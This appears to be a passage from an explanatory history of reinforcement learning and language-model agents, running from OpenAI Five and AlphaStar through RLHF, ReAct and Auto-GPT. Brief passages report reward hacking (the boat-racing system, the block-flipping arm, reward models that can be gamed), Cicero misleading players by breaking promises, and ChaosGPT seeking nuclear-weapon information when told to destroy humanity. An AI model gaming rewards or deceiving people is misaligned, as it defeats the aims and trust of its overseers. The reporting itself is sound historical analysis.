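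The minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If the good action's probability has fallen to 0.05, r is 0.5 and the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective still rewards raising the probability. Even with clipping, training on other actions can push a probability outside the range because it changes the same network.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's policy was a recurrent network with about 159 million weights. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next, which let the system use information it had seen earlier but could no longer see. A separate copy of the network controlled each of the five characters. In training, the system played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

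Waiting for each match to end would have left the training data badly out of date, so the machines running the games sent in data every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play. Training used a value forecast in place of the match's remaining rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that data only a few minutes old significantly slowed early training, and using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

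As the system improved, the team raised the discount factor to about 0.9998, which lengthened the effective horizon from one minute to 14. They also continued training a skilled version that had a three-minute horizon, using longer horizons. Its win rate rose for horizons of up to 6–12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. Long horizons had hurt performance in other experiments, so the batches of up to three million steps probably helped by averaging out the noise.

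The experiment is weaker evidence about sparse rewards because the team's reward function also counted events such as deaths and collecting resources. The team considered these extra signals important for success. OpenAI Five therefore rarely had to learn from the final result alone which of 20,000 steps had led to a victory.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The public then played 7,257 games against it over four days, and it won 99.4% of them. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, it won 99.0%, though 29 teams beat it.

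The victory came with several restrictions:

- The game had 117 characters, but OpenAI Five supported only 17.
- The team removed items that let a player control several units at once.
- Hand-written scripts decided which items and abilities to buy and controlled the courier that delivers items.
- The system received about 16,000 numbers describing the match at each step, so it didn't have to interpret the screen.

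Training ran for ten months. The network updates used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, equivalent to a machine performing 770 quadrillion operations per second for a full day. Updates accounted for around 30% of the cost, since running the games took tens of thousands of processors. The team made over twenty changes to the network or the game during the run, transferring the learned weights each time.

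Afterwards, they trained a new system from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new system won more than 98% of its games against the original. Much of the original system's time and computation had therefore gone into working out how to set up the training.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind faced similar problems in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army while much of the map is hidden. Its system, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate recorded human games. Random play would almost never produce a sensible sequence of buildings and units, so imitation gave reinforcement learning a competent starting point. Later training still used human replays, for example by giving the system statistics on the order in which people constructed buildings.

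Simple self-play was a poor fit for StarCraft because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence may beat the early attack, and investing in the economy may beat the defence. A system that learns only to beat its latest version can cycle through these strategies and forget how to beat the earlier ones.

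AlphaStar trained in a league of agents to play StarCraft II. Its main agents played against many opponents, including earlier versions of themselves, while other agents trained specifically to find weaknesses. The main agents had to fix those weaknesses without losing their ability to beat the rest of the league. During training, AlphaStar's value network also received information about the game that was hidden from the policy, which made its forecasts more accurate. In 2019, AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster league and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server.

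### Did deep reinforcement learning work?

Before most of these results, Irpan (2018), who worked on reinforcement learning himself, argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that the famous successes were exceptions. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this was right at least 70% of the time.

Some of Irpan's complaints look much weaker after 2020. He wrote that no exploration method worked consistently across environments, and Agent57 came close to providing one, at least within Atari. He also thought models of images were usually too hard to learn, and pointed out that plain tree search with access to the Atari emulator easily outperformed DQN. MuZero combined search with learning and planned without the emulator.

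OpenAI Five partly addressed his worry that systems trained against each other fail against unfamiliar opponents. In his example, laser-tag players did well against their training partners but badly against players from an otherwise identical training run. OpenAI Five won nearly all its games against more than 3,000 unfamiliar teams. But those teams all played the game it had trained on, so the result is little evidence of transfer to new tasks.

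Irpan objected that Rainbow, an improved DQN, needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach the median human level on games most people learn in minutes. Methods became more efficient. With 200 million frames per game, a version of MuZero reached a median score of 731% of human level, compared with Rainbow's 231%. But researchers also set records by using far more experience, including 20 billion frames per game for the main version of MuZero. They could generate that much experience because they had simulators, which most real-world problems lack.

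Irpan's objection about rewards remained largely unanswered. He described a boat-racing system that earned more points by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race, and a robot arm that flipped a block over because its reward depended on the height of the block's underside. When researchers at Salesforce used RL to improve a text summarizer's score on an automatic measure, the score rose but the summaries were poor, and they chose a different model. Board games avoid this problem because winning is the goal and is easy to check. OpenAI Five avoided it only partly, because people who knew the game had to decide what to reward besides winning.

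The large projects also did not show that training had become reliable. When Irpan trained a system to balance a simulated pendulum, three of ten runs failed, although only the random starting conditions differed. OpenAI's second Dota 2 run succeeded, but one repetition is limited evidence of reliability. The team also acknowledged that they had settled many details, including some large ones, without full tests because each experiment was expensive.

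Researchers disagreed about how much had changed. About two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler claimed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of the problems, citing better use of data, learning from human preferences and more robust behaviour. *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?* found no sign that the pessimists were wrong. They thought RL worked only with huge amounts of data and on problems where a system could be tested on what it had trained on.

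The game results fit the pessimists' description fairly well. They also fit the conditions Irpan had listed as favourable, including unlimited simulated experience, self-play and a clear or frequent reward. Outside games, he had found only two uses of deep RL in real products or operations, both at Google: reducing power use in data centres and automating the design of neural networks.

Irpan did expect progress, and he thought one plausible route was to learn from existing data first and use RL only for fine-tuning. AlphaGo had started this way, with human games, and AlphaStar did the same a year after his essay.

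## 2019 to 2023: from single games to open-ended tasks

By 2020, reinforcement learning could master difficult games, but each system needed an enormous amount of experience and learned little that helped with other games. Over the next few years, researchers tried to make systems learn more from each hour of play. They also began to train systems that could handle many tasks, including some that were not in their training.

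### Atari in two hours

The Atari 100k benchmark allows a system 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game, which is roughly how long the human players in the comparison practiced. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero, which plans with a learned model, under this limit. Its median score was 23% of the human level. They made three changes to produce EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109%.

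- **More to learn from each step.** MuZero's model learns from rewards, values and search results, which give it little information per step. EfficientZero also trains the model's predicted hidden state to match the one it computes from the next real screen. A hidden state contains hundreds of numbers, so each step teaches the model much more.
- **Totals instead of exact timing.** In Pong, anyone can see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but it is hard to predict the exact frame on which the opponent will score. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps, so small timing errors do less harm.
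- **Fresher targets.** With so little data, the system has to reuse play from its older, weaker policies. The older the play, the fewer of its recorded rewards EfficientZero uses. It estimates the rest by running a new search with the current policy.

Matching the hidden states mattered most. Without it, the median fell to 34%, compared with 55% without the reward totals and 84% without the fresher targets.

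EfficientZero's mean score was 194% of the human level, but it would be about 145% without Breakout, where it scored about 1,430%. It beat the human score on 14 of the 26 games but failed where rewards were sparse, scoring 97 points on Private Eye compared with 69,571 for the human. Even so, it needed only 1/500 as much play as DQN to reach a similar level. The original method required a fixed list of actions, so the team divided each control of a simulated robot into five settings. A successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), also handles continuous control.

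### Practising inside a world model

EfficientZero uses its learned model to search before each move. Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its model as a place to practise. The first version, from 2019, handled only continuous control, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari. For the third, DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained three networks at the same time:

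- The world model compresses each observation into a short code. From the codes and actions so far, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue.
- The critic forecasts the return from each situation.
- The actor is the policy.

Practice starts from a moment in stored play. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and this repeats for about 15 steps without contact with the real game. The critic's forecast replaces all later rewards. The actor then learns by policy gradient, with the critic's forecasts as the baseline. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trained on each real step about 32 times and could imagine 15 further steps each time, which gave the actor around 480 steps of practice for every step of real play.

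Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 has to reconstruct the whole screen from its code. This gives it something to learn from every screen, even when rewards are rare, though it seems wasteful if much of the screen is background. When the team stopped individual training signals from shaping the codes, reconstruction turned out to matter more than rewards and values, which fits with what Ye and colleagues found.

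Earlier methods often needed new settings for each kind of task, partly because rewards differ so much in size. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 10 into 2.4 and a million into 13.8. It also rescales large returns so that the same amount of exploration works across tasks. With one group of settings, it beat PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, in all eight groups of tasks, which contained more than 150 tasks in total. On Atari, it outperformed MuZero with the same amount of play and much less computation. The team still trained a new network for each task, however, so the method was general but the resulting skills were not.

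### The steps to a diamond

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a randomly generated world. It has no fixed goal, but researchers adopted finding a diamond as a test because it requires a long chain of steps:

1. Chop a tree for logs, and turn these into planks, sticks and a crafting table.
2. Make a wooden pickaxe and use it to mine cobblestone.
3. Make a stone pickaxe and use it to mine iron ore.
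4. Build a furnace from cobblestone and smelt the ore into iron ingots.
5. Make an iron pickaxe, dig deep underground, and find and mine a diamond.

Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Random exploration fails at the first step, chopping a log, which takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

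Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, pretrained their system on online videos. A video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, and the system needs both to learn to imitate the player. The OpenAI team therefore paid people to play while software recorded their actions, then used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers actions from video.

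Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the network also receives the video frames that follow the action. If a menu has just opened, for example, the player probably pressed the menu key. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The team used it to label 70,000 hours of video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

Imitation alone produced a weak player, which made 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then applied RL, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The results depended heavily on the starting point:

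- From random weights, the system got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
- From the imitation policy, it learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but not to smelt iron.
- From an imitation policy with extra training on videos of the early game, it found a diamond in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

People with the same goal and time limit found a diamond in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%.

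RL could also erase a skill before the system needed it. While learning to chop trees, the policy could forget what it had picked up about furnaces from the videos. The team therefore penalized the policy for moving too far from the imitation policy. Without this penalty, the system never got past the crafting table.

### Diamonds without demonstrations

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without copying human play. It used 100 million steps of experience, about 1/140 of what VPT used in its RL stage, and trained on a single graphics chip for nine days. It found at least one diamond in each of its ten training runs, but at the end of training it found one in only 0.4% of episodes.

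The system also worked on an easier version of the task. Hafner and colleagues used a setting that made blocks easier to break, since breaking them normally requires holding a key down, which is hard for a policy that chooses actions partly at random. Crafting an item took one action instead of a series of mouse movements. The system also received a list of the items it was carrying, while VPT had only the screen.

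Credit assignment was also easier than the length of the task suggests. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. DreamerV3 could still learn a 20-minute task because the designers gave it a point for each of 12 milestone items, ending with the diamond. These choices don't explain the whole result, since three other RL methods trained for as long on the same task and never found a diamond.

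*Nature* published the DreamerV3 work in 2025. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) took the low diamond rate as a sign of trouble with long tasks, possibly because the world model doesn't remember enough.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap then removed practice in the game altogether in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Their system, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from 2,541 hours of VPT's recorded human play. It imitated the players, then improved through RL inside the world model. Training this way could be useful for robots, which can break things or hurt people while they are learning.

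| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play used | 70,000 hours of video, plus about 2,000 hours with recorded actions | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
| Practice in the game | 14 billion steps | 100 million steps | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

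The diamond rates aren't directly comparable because the conditions differ so much. Dreamer 4's 0.7% also represents only about seven successes in 1,000 episodes. Its 29% success rate for the iron pickaxe is stronger evidence. A version of Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, reached 11% after learning to imitate the same players. But the researchers helped Dreamer 4 with planning by giving it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond.

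### Adapting within a few attempts

Researchers tested each of these Minecraft systems on the task it had trained for. In XLand, a 3D environment introduced in 2021, DeepMind instead generated a huge variety of tasks and tested systems on ones they hadn't trained on. Each task combines a world, a goal and sometimes other players.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended XLand with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The new version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and can hide some of the rules, so the player has to experiment to find them.

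DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. AdA keeps its memory when the world resets after each attempt. It can use what it discovers in the first attempt to earn reward in later ones, so training favours policies that experiment early. During testing, the network's weights stay fixed, so AdA can improve only by using its memory.

Most randomly generated tasks are either too easy or too hard to teach AdA much. The team tried two ways of choosing better ones.

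The simpler method compares AdA's score on a task with the score of a policy that does nothing. AdA trains on the task only if the two scores meet certain conditions. This can rule out, for example, tasks that reward the player no matter what it does.

The more effective method keeps an archive of useful tasks. For each task, it estimates AdA's regret, the gap between AdA's score and the best possible score. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the method uses substitutes such as the size of AdA's prediction errors. A new task replaces the archived task with the lowest regret if the new task's regret is higher. As AdA masters a task, its regret on that task falls, and a harder task can take its place. The method uses only AdA's last attempt to estimate regret, so it favours tasks that remain difficult after several tries.

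Both methods worked much better than choosing tasks at random. The tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method was explicitly designed to make them so.

AdA's scores rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the humans had some trouble with lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed on a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in its training.

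AdA is the strongest evidence here that RL can produce a general ability to solve new tasks, but the tasks all came from XLand or followed its rules. AdA also still needed a lot of experience, and could adapt in minutes because it had already trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

### One network for hundreds of tasks

DeepMind's Gato covered a wider range of activities. It was a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, *A Generalist Agent*, 2022). The network could also chat and caption pictures.

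Gato could do all this because the team converted words, patches of images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into one format, a long sequence of tokens. The network learned to predict the next word or action, much as a language model predicts text. To show Gato which task to perform, the researchers usually started the sequence with part of a successful demonstration.

Gato scored above half the expert level on more than 450 tasks. But it learned by imitating experts, which for the simulated tasks were mostly specialist RL systems. The team kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score. Gato could therefore combine many skills in one network, but someone first had to produce an expert for each new kind of task.

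Sharing one network across many tasks didn't clearly improve performance on each of them. Gato reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari beat the human score on 44. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared design.

Later results were more encouraging. RoboCat, a 2023 system for robot arms, trained on 250 tasks and could outperform networks that specialized in one task. According to *RoboCat* (2023), it had only three to six times the capacity of a specialized network.

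*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) started from a model that had already learned from text and images, instead of training a network from scratch. The resulting system picked up objects in 83% of attempts in unfamiliar simulated scenes. It beat an RL policy that had access to the simulator's exact state.

For some researchers, building more agentic systems was a goal in itself, apart from any practical use. Chan and colleagues cite Gato as an example.

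### Negotiating in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, everyone negotiates in private and then moves at the same time. Players need allies but can break any agreement. A player therefore needs to persuade others and judge which promises to believe, as well as plan a strategy.

Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, combined a language model with a planning program. The language model had 2.7 billion weights and learned from human games and conversations. On each turn, Cicero worked in four stages:

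1. It used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do.
2. The planning program looked for good moves against those predictions, while taking into account how people usually play.
3. The language model wrote messages that fit the planned moves and the moves Cicero wanted from the other player.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

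If Cicero planned to attack Austria and wanted Italy's support, for example, its language model would receive both moves and write a message proposing them to Italy. If Italy refused, Cicero could change its predictions and make a new plan. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that its messages followed its plans and that it generally didn't lie. Cicero could still mislead someone by changing its plan after making a promise.

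Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

The league results don't show how much Cicero's negotiating contributed to its wins. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, and found that it won through strong strategy but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

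Cicero was also much more specialized than Gato or AdA. Its developers built the planning, message-writing and filtering specifically for Diplomacy, and it needed records of people playing it. Researchers have since tried to reduce this dependence. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes one system that learns through self-play and another that needs little extra training. It also introduces software that lets any large language model play the full game.

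### Generated worlds

More recent systems combine a language model's broad knowledge with practice in virtual worlds. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses the Gemini foundation model to follow instructions in many 3D games. Gemini can also generate tasks for the system and score its attempts, which reduces the need for people to write a reward for every skill.

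DeepMind has also tested SIMA 2 in worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from written descriptions. These worlds could provide far more varied training than a collection of existing games. But Hafner and colleagues say that Genie 3 allows only camera movement and a single general-purpose "interact" button, and that such models still struggle with the precise physics of objects. Many also need several graphics chips to run one scene in real time.

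Dreamer 4's world model accepts the full range of mouse and keyboard actions in Minecraft, and the team also trained a version on recordings of robots. In a test of the Minecraft version, a person playing inside the simulation completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model that the team tested. The earlier model often generated large structures after the player placed only a few blocks.

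The world model also needed few recordings of which keys people pressed. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model kept 85% of the improvement it gained from having actions for every hour, on one measure of image accuracy. It could also apply what it learned about actions in Minecraft's ordinary landscape to two very different regions that appeared only in videos without recorded actions. Developers might therefore be able to train such models mostly on ordinary video, which is much easier to collect.

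Memory is a serious limit for long tasks. Dreamer 4's world model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, while finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. In the simulation, items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason, so a policy trained there may learn from events that could never happen in the game.

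## 2020 to 2023: language models begin to act

Systems such as VPT and DreamerV3 had to learn how Minecraft works from videos or their own play. A pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about what people do with objects and in what order. If someone asks how to make tea, a large model will usually list boiling the water before pouring it, which is a rough plan.

Besides giving RL some early successes to reinforce, language models provide a common format for very different tasks, as Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of agentic systems. A person can state a goal in words, and the same model can read a web page or an error message and respond with a search query or a command.

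But a model that predicts text doesn't automatically do what people ask. It may follow a question with more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions. Researchers first had to get models to perform tasks on request.

### Examples in the prompt

Before 2020, adapting a language model to a new task usually took thousands of labelled examples and another round of training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large enough model could often do a new task without further training, given a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input. The paper's model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion weights.

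If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is that word's translation, so the model can translate by predicting text. Giving the model examples in this way is called few-shot prompting. The model's weights stay fixed, as AdA's did when it adapted to new tasks in XLand. GPT-3's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

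On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it matched or beat models that were trained specifically for the task and also answered from memory. GPT-3 was much weaker on some other tasks. For instance, it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another.

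Brown and colleagues could not tell to what extent GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognizing tasks from its training. They also expected pure prediction to reach its limits. They suggested that a virtual assistant might be better thought of as taking actions toward a goal, and proposed learning the objective from people and using reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning before answering

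GPT-3 normally had to give its answer straight away, which works badly for problems with several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the examples in the prompt so that each included the steps of the solution before the answer.

In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With ordinary examples, the model answered 27. With worked examples, it subtracted 20 from 23, then added 6 and answered 9. Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion weights, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K.

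Worked examples might help for reasons other than the reasoning itself, so the Google team tested some alternatives:

- The model might benefit from producing more text before it answers, which gives it more computation. But writing a row of dots first left performance about where it had been.
- The examples might remind the model of relevant facts. But putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.
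- The model might only need to write down the equation. This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K.

The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they wrote no steps. Even large models made many mistakes. Of 50 wrong answers from one of them, 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence in their reasoning.

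The same format worked for plans. In one of the team's examples, a user asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit. The solution starts with the reasoning that an energy bar would do, then lists commands to find it, pick it up and bring it to the user.

### A reward model trained on preferences

Few-shot prompting still required users to construct suitable examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to follow plain instructions. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which replaces a hand-written reward with one learned from people's preferences. Earlier researchers had used it on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. OpenAI's version had three stages:

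1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used roughly 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The imitation model wrote responses to 31,000 more prompts. PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

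The reward model gives each response a number, r. Its predicted probability that a person will prefer response A to response B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the contractor prefers A. If the contractor preferred B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. A ranking of nine responses provides 36 such pairs for training.

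The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy can learn to produce text that scores well without being good, as happened with the summarizer that Irpan described. Ouyang and colleagues therefore penalized the policy for moving too far from the imitation model, much as Baker and colleagues had done in Minecraft.

The resulting models, InstructGPT, were far more useful than GPT-3. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-weight version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions about code and in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in its training.

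RLHF made it possible to use RL on tasks where no program could calculate a reward. The lack of such a program had been one of the main barriers to using RL outside games. But each episode consisted of one prompt and one response, so InstructGPT never had to act, see what happened and try something else.

### A trained web browser

OpenAI had already used similar training for a longer task. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only browser for GPT-3. At each step, the model read a summary containing the question, part of the current page and some information about its progress, then issued a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. After up to 100 commands, the model used its saved quotations to write an answer with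 references.

GPT-3 couldn't issue commands in the required format, so the team first trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also collected 21,500 comparisons between answers and trained a reward model on most of them. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest predicted reward. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit, the source of most of the questions, 69% of the time.

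RL contributed surprisingly little. Judges preferred the RL model's answers to those of the model trained only to imitate people 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. Combining RL with this selection method brought no significant further benefit, so the team left RL out of the final system. Selection may have worked better partly because the web is unpredictable, and a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and evaluate afterwards which visits were useful.

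WebGPT also shows how hard it was to train a model on a sequence of actions. Most of the steps were browsing, but the quality of the final answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward than the browsing did. Nakano and colleagues therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotations after each browsing episode, which roughly doubled how much it learned from each episode.

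### Plans that a robot can carry out

A language model can write a sensible plan that is useless to a robot in a particular room. For a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot. Irpan, who had told most people that RL couldn't solve their problem, was a co-author.

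The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. The language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step. A value function, trained by RL with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, estimated whether the robot could complete the skill from where it was. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest result. With made-up numbers for the spilled drink, the first choice might look like this:

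| Skill | Useful next step | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The language model alone would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there, whereas SayCan finds one first. The value function then gives picking up the sponge a much higher chance of success, and the system scores every skill again. It continues until "done" scores highest.

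In tests on 101 instructions, including the value function nearly doubled performance. A better language model also improved the robot's performance, without any new training of its physical skills. But SayCan could only combine skills that engineers had already given it, and training those skills still required human demonstrations, simulation and people to judge whether the robot had succeeded.

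### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the written reasoning of chain-of-thought prompting, which lets a model reason without checking anything, with the ability to act shown by WebGPT, which did not write down its reasoning. The model writes a thought, chooses an action, reads the resulting observation and writes another thought. The thoughts change nothing outside the model, but they stay in the prompt and influence its later choices.

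One version could search for a Wikipedia article, look for a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. Suppose the question is whether Frank Gehry or the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born first. A run might look like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need to know who designed the opera house. | Search for "Sydney Opera House" | The architect was Jørn Utzon. |
| Now I need Utzon's year of birth. | Search for "Jørn Utzon" | He was born in 1918. |
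| I also need Gehry's. | Search for "Frank Gehry" | He was born in 1929. |
| 1918 is earlier, so the answer is Utzon. | Finish with "Jørn Utzon" | |

The team gave PaLM between one and six examples of such runs, without additional training. They tested it on questions that require several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), claim checking (FEVER), household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). The last column shows systems trained on examples of the task.

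| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% | 67.5% |
| FEVER | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 89.5% |
| ALFWorld | Not tested | 45% | 71% | 37% |
| WebShop | Not tested | 30.1% | 40.0% | 29.1% |

ReAct did much better than the trained systems on the two interactive tasks, although the WebShop system had learned from about 1,000 human demonstrations and the ALFWorld system from 100,000 expert runs for each type of task. The ALFWorld comparison somewhat overstates ReAct's advantage. The 71% comes from the best of six prompts, which averaged 57%, and the comparison omits a fine-tuned GPT-2 model that had done much better than the trained system listed in the table. On WebShop, human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

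On HotpotQA, looking things up reduced invented facts but introduced other problems. In a sample of failures, 56% of those from reasoning alone involved made-up facts or reasoning, compared with none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and a common one was repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

Later researchers questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld mainly to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could make performance worse. This explanation fits the original set-up, in which each of ALFWorld's six task types had its own examples, but it doesn't easily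 explain why the same examples worked less well in the original tests when the thoughts were removed. Even so, a method that depends on closely matched examples is poorly suited to tasks that nobody has anticipated.

### Learning when to use a tool

ReAct's users had to show the model how to use each tool. *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023), from Meta, introduced a way for a model to produce its own training data. Given a few examples of calls to tools such as a calculator, a calendar and a search engine, the model suggested places in ordinary documents where a call might help, and a program ran the calls.

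The system kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. In the sentence "18 of the 24 students, or 75%, passed," a calculator result of 0.75 just before the percentage might raise the model's probability for "75%" from 0.1 to 0.8. Its prediction loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, would fall from 2.3 to 0.2. Asking the calendar for today's date wouldn't help, so the system would remove that call. The model then trained on the documents with the useful calls included.

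With only 6.7 billion weights, Toolformer solved 40.4% of one set of maths problems, compared with 14.0% for GPT-3. It had learned when a single action was useful, but it couldn't pass one tool's result to another or refine a search after seeing the results, so longer tasks still depended on a loop like ReAct's.

### Auto-GPT

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT. It was a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it observations, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Richards didn't train a model. Users typed in a name and role for their assistant and up to five goals, such as researching the market for waterproof shoes and writing a report. The program then repeated four steps:

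1. It assembled a prompt with the role, the goals, a list of commands, the latest results and relevant notes from earlier. The commands included searching the web, reading pages, writing files and running code.
2. GPT-4 replied in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command.
3. The program asked the user to approve the command. Users could also approve many steps in advance or turn off approval altogether, which the instructions warned might make the program run forever.
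4. It ran the command, saved the result and started again.

This was essentially ReAct's loop with more tools, a searchable memory and any goal the user wrote. In Chan and colleagues' terms, it scored high on underspecification and, with approval turned off, on directness of impact. It was much weaker at long-term planning.

Auto-GPT topped GitHub's list of trending projects within days. In about a month, it had more than 100,000 stars, well ahead of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks that had been public for over six years. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest rather than successful use. Similar programs quickly appeared. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it searched for information about nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter.

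People who tried to use Auto-GPT for useful work often found that it got stuck. It repeated searches, reread the same pages, or kept dividing a goal into smaller tasks without finishing any. The design made this likely because, when an action produced nothing useful, the next prompt was almost the same as the last one, so the model was likely to produce nearly the same command again. As older results dropped out of the prompt, the program could also lose its record of what it had already tried. Nothing outside GPT-4 checked whether a goal had been met, so the program relied on the model's own assessment of its progress.

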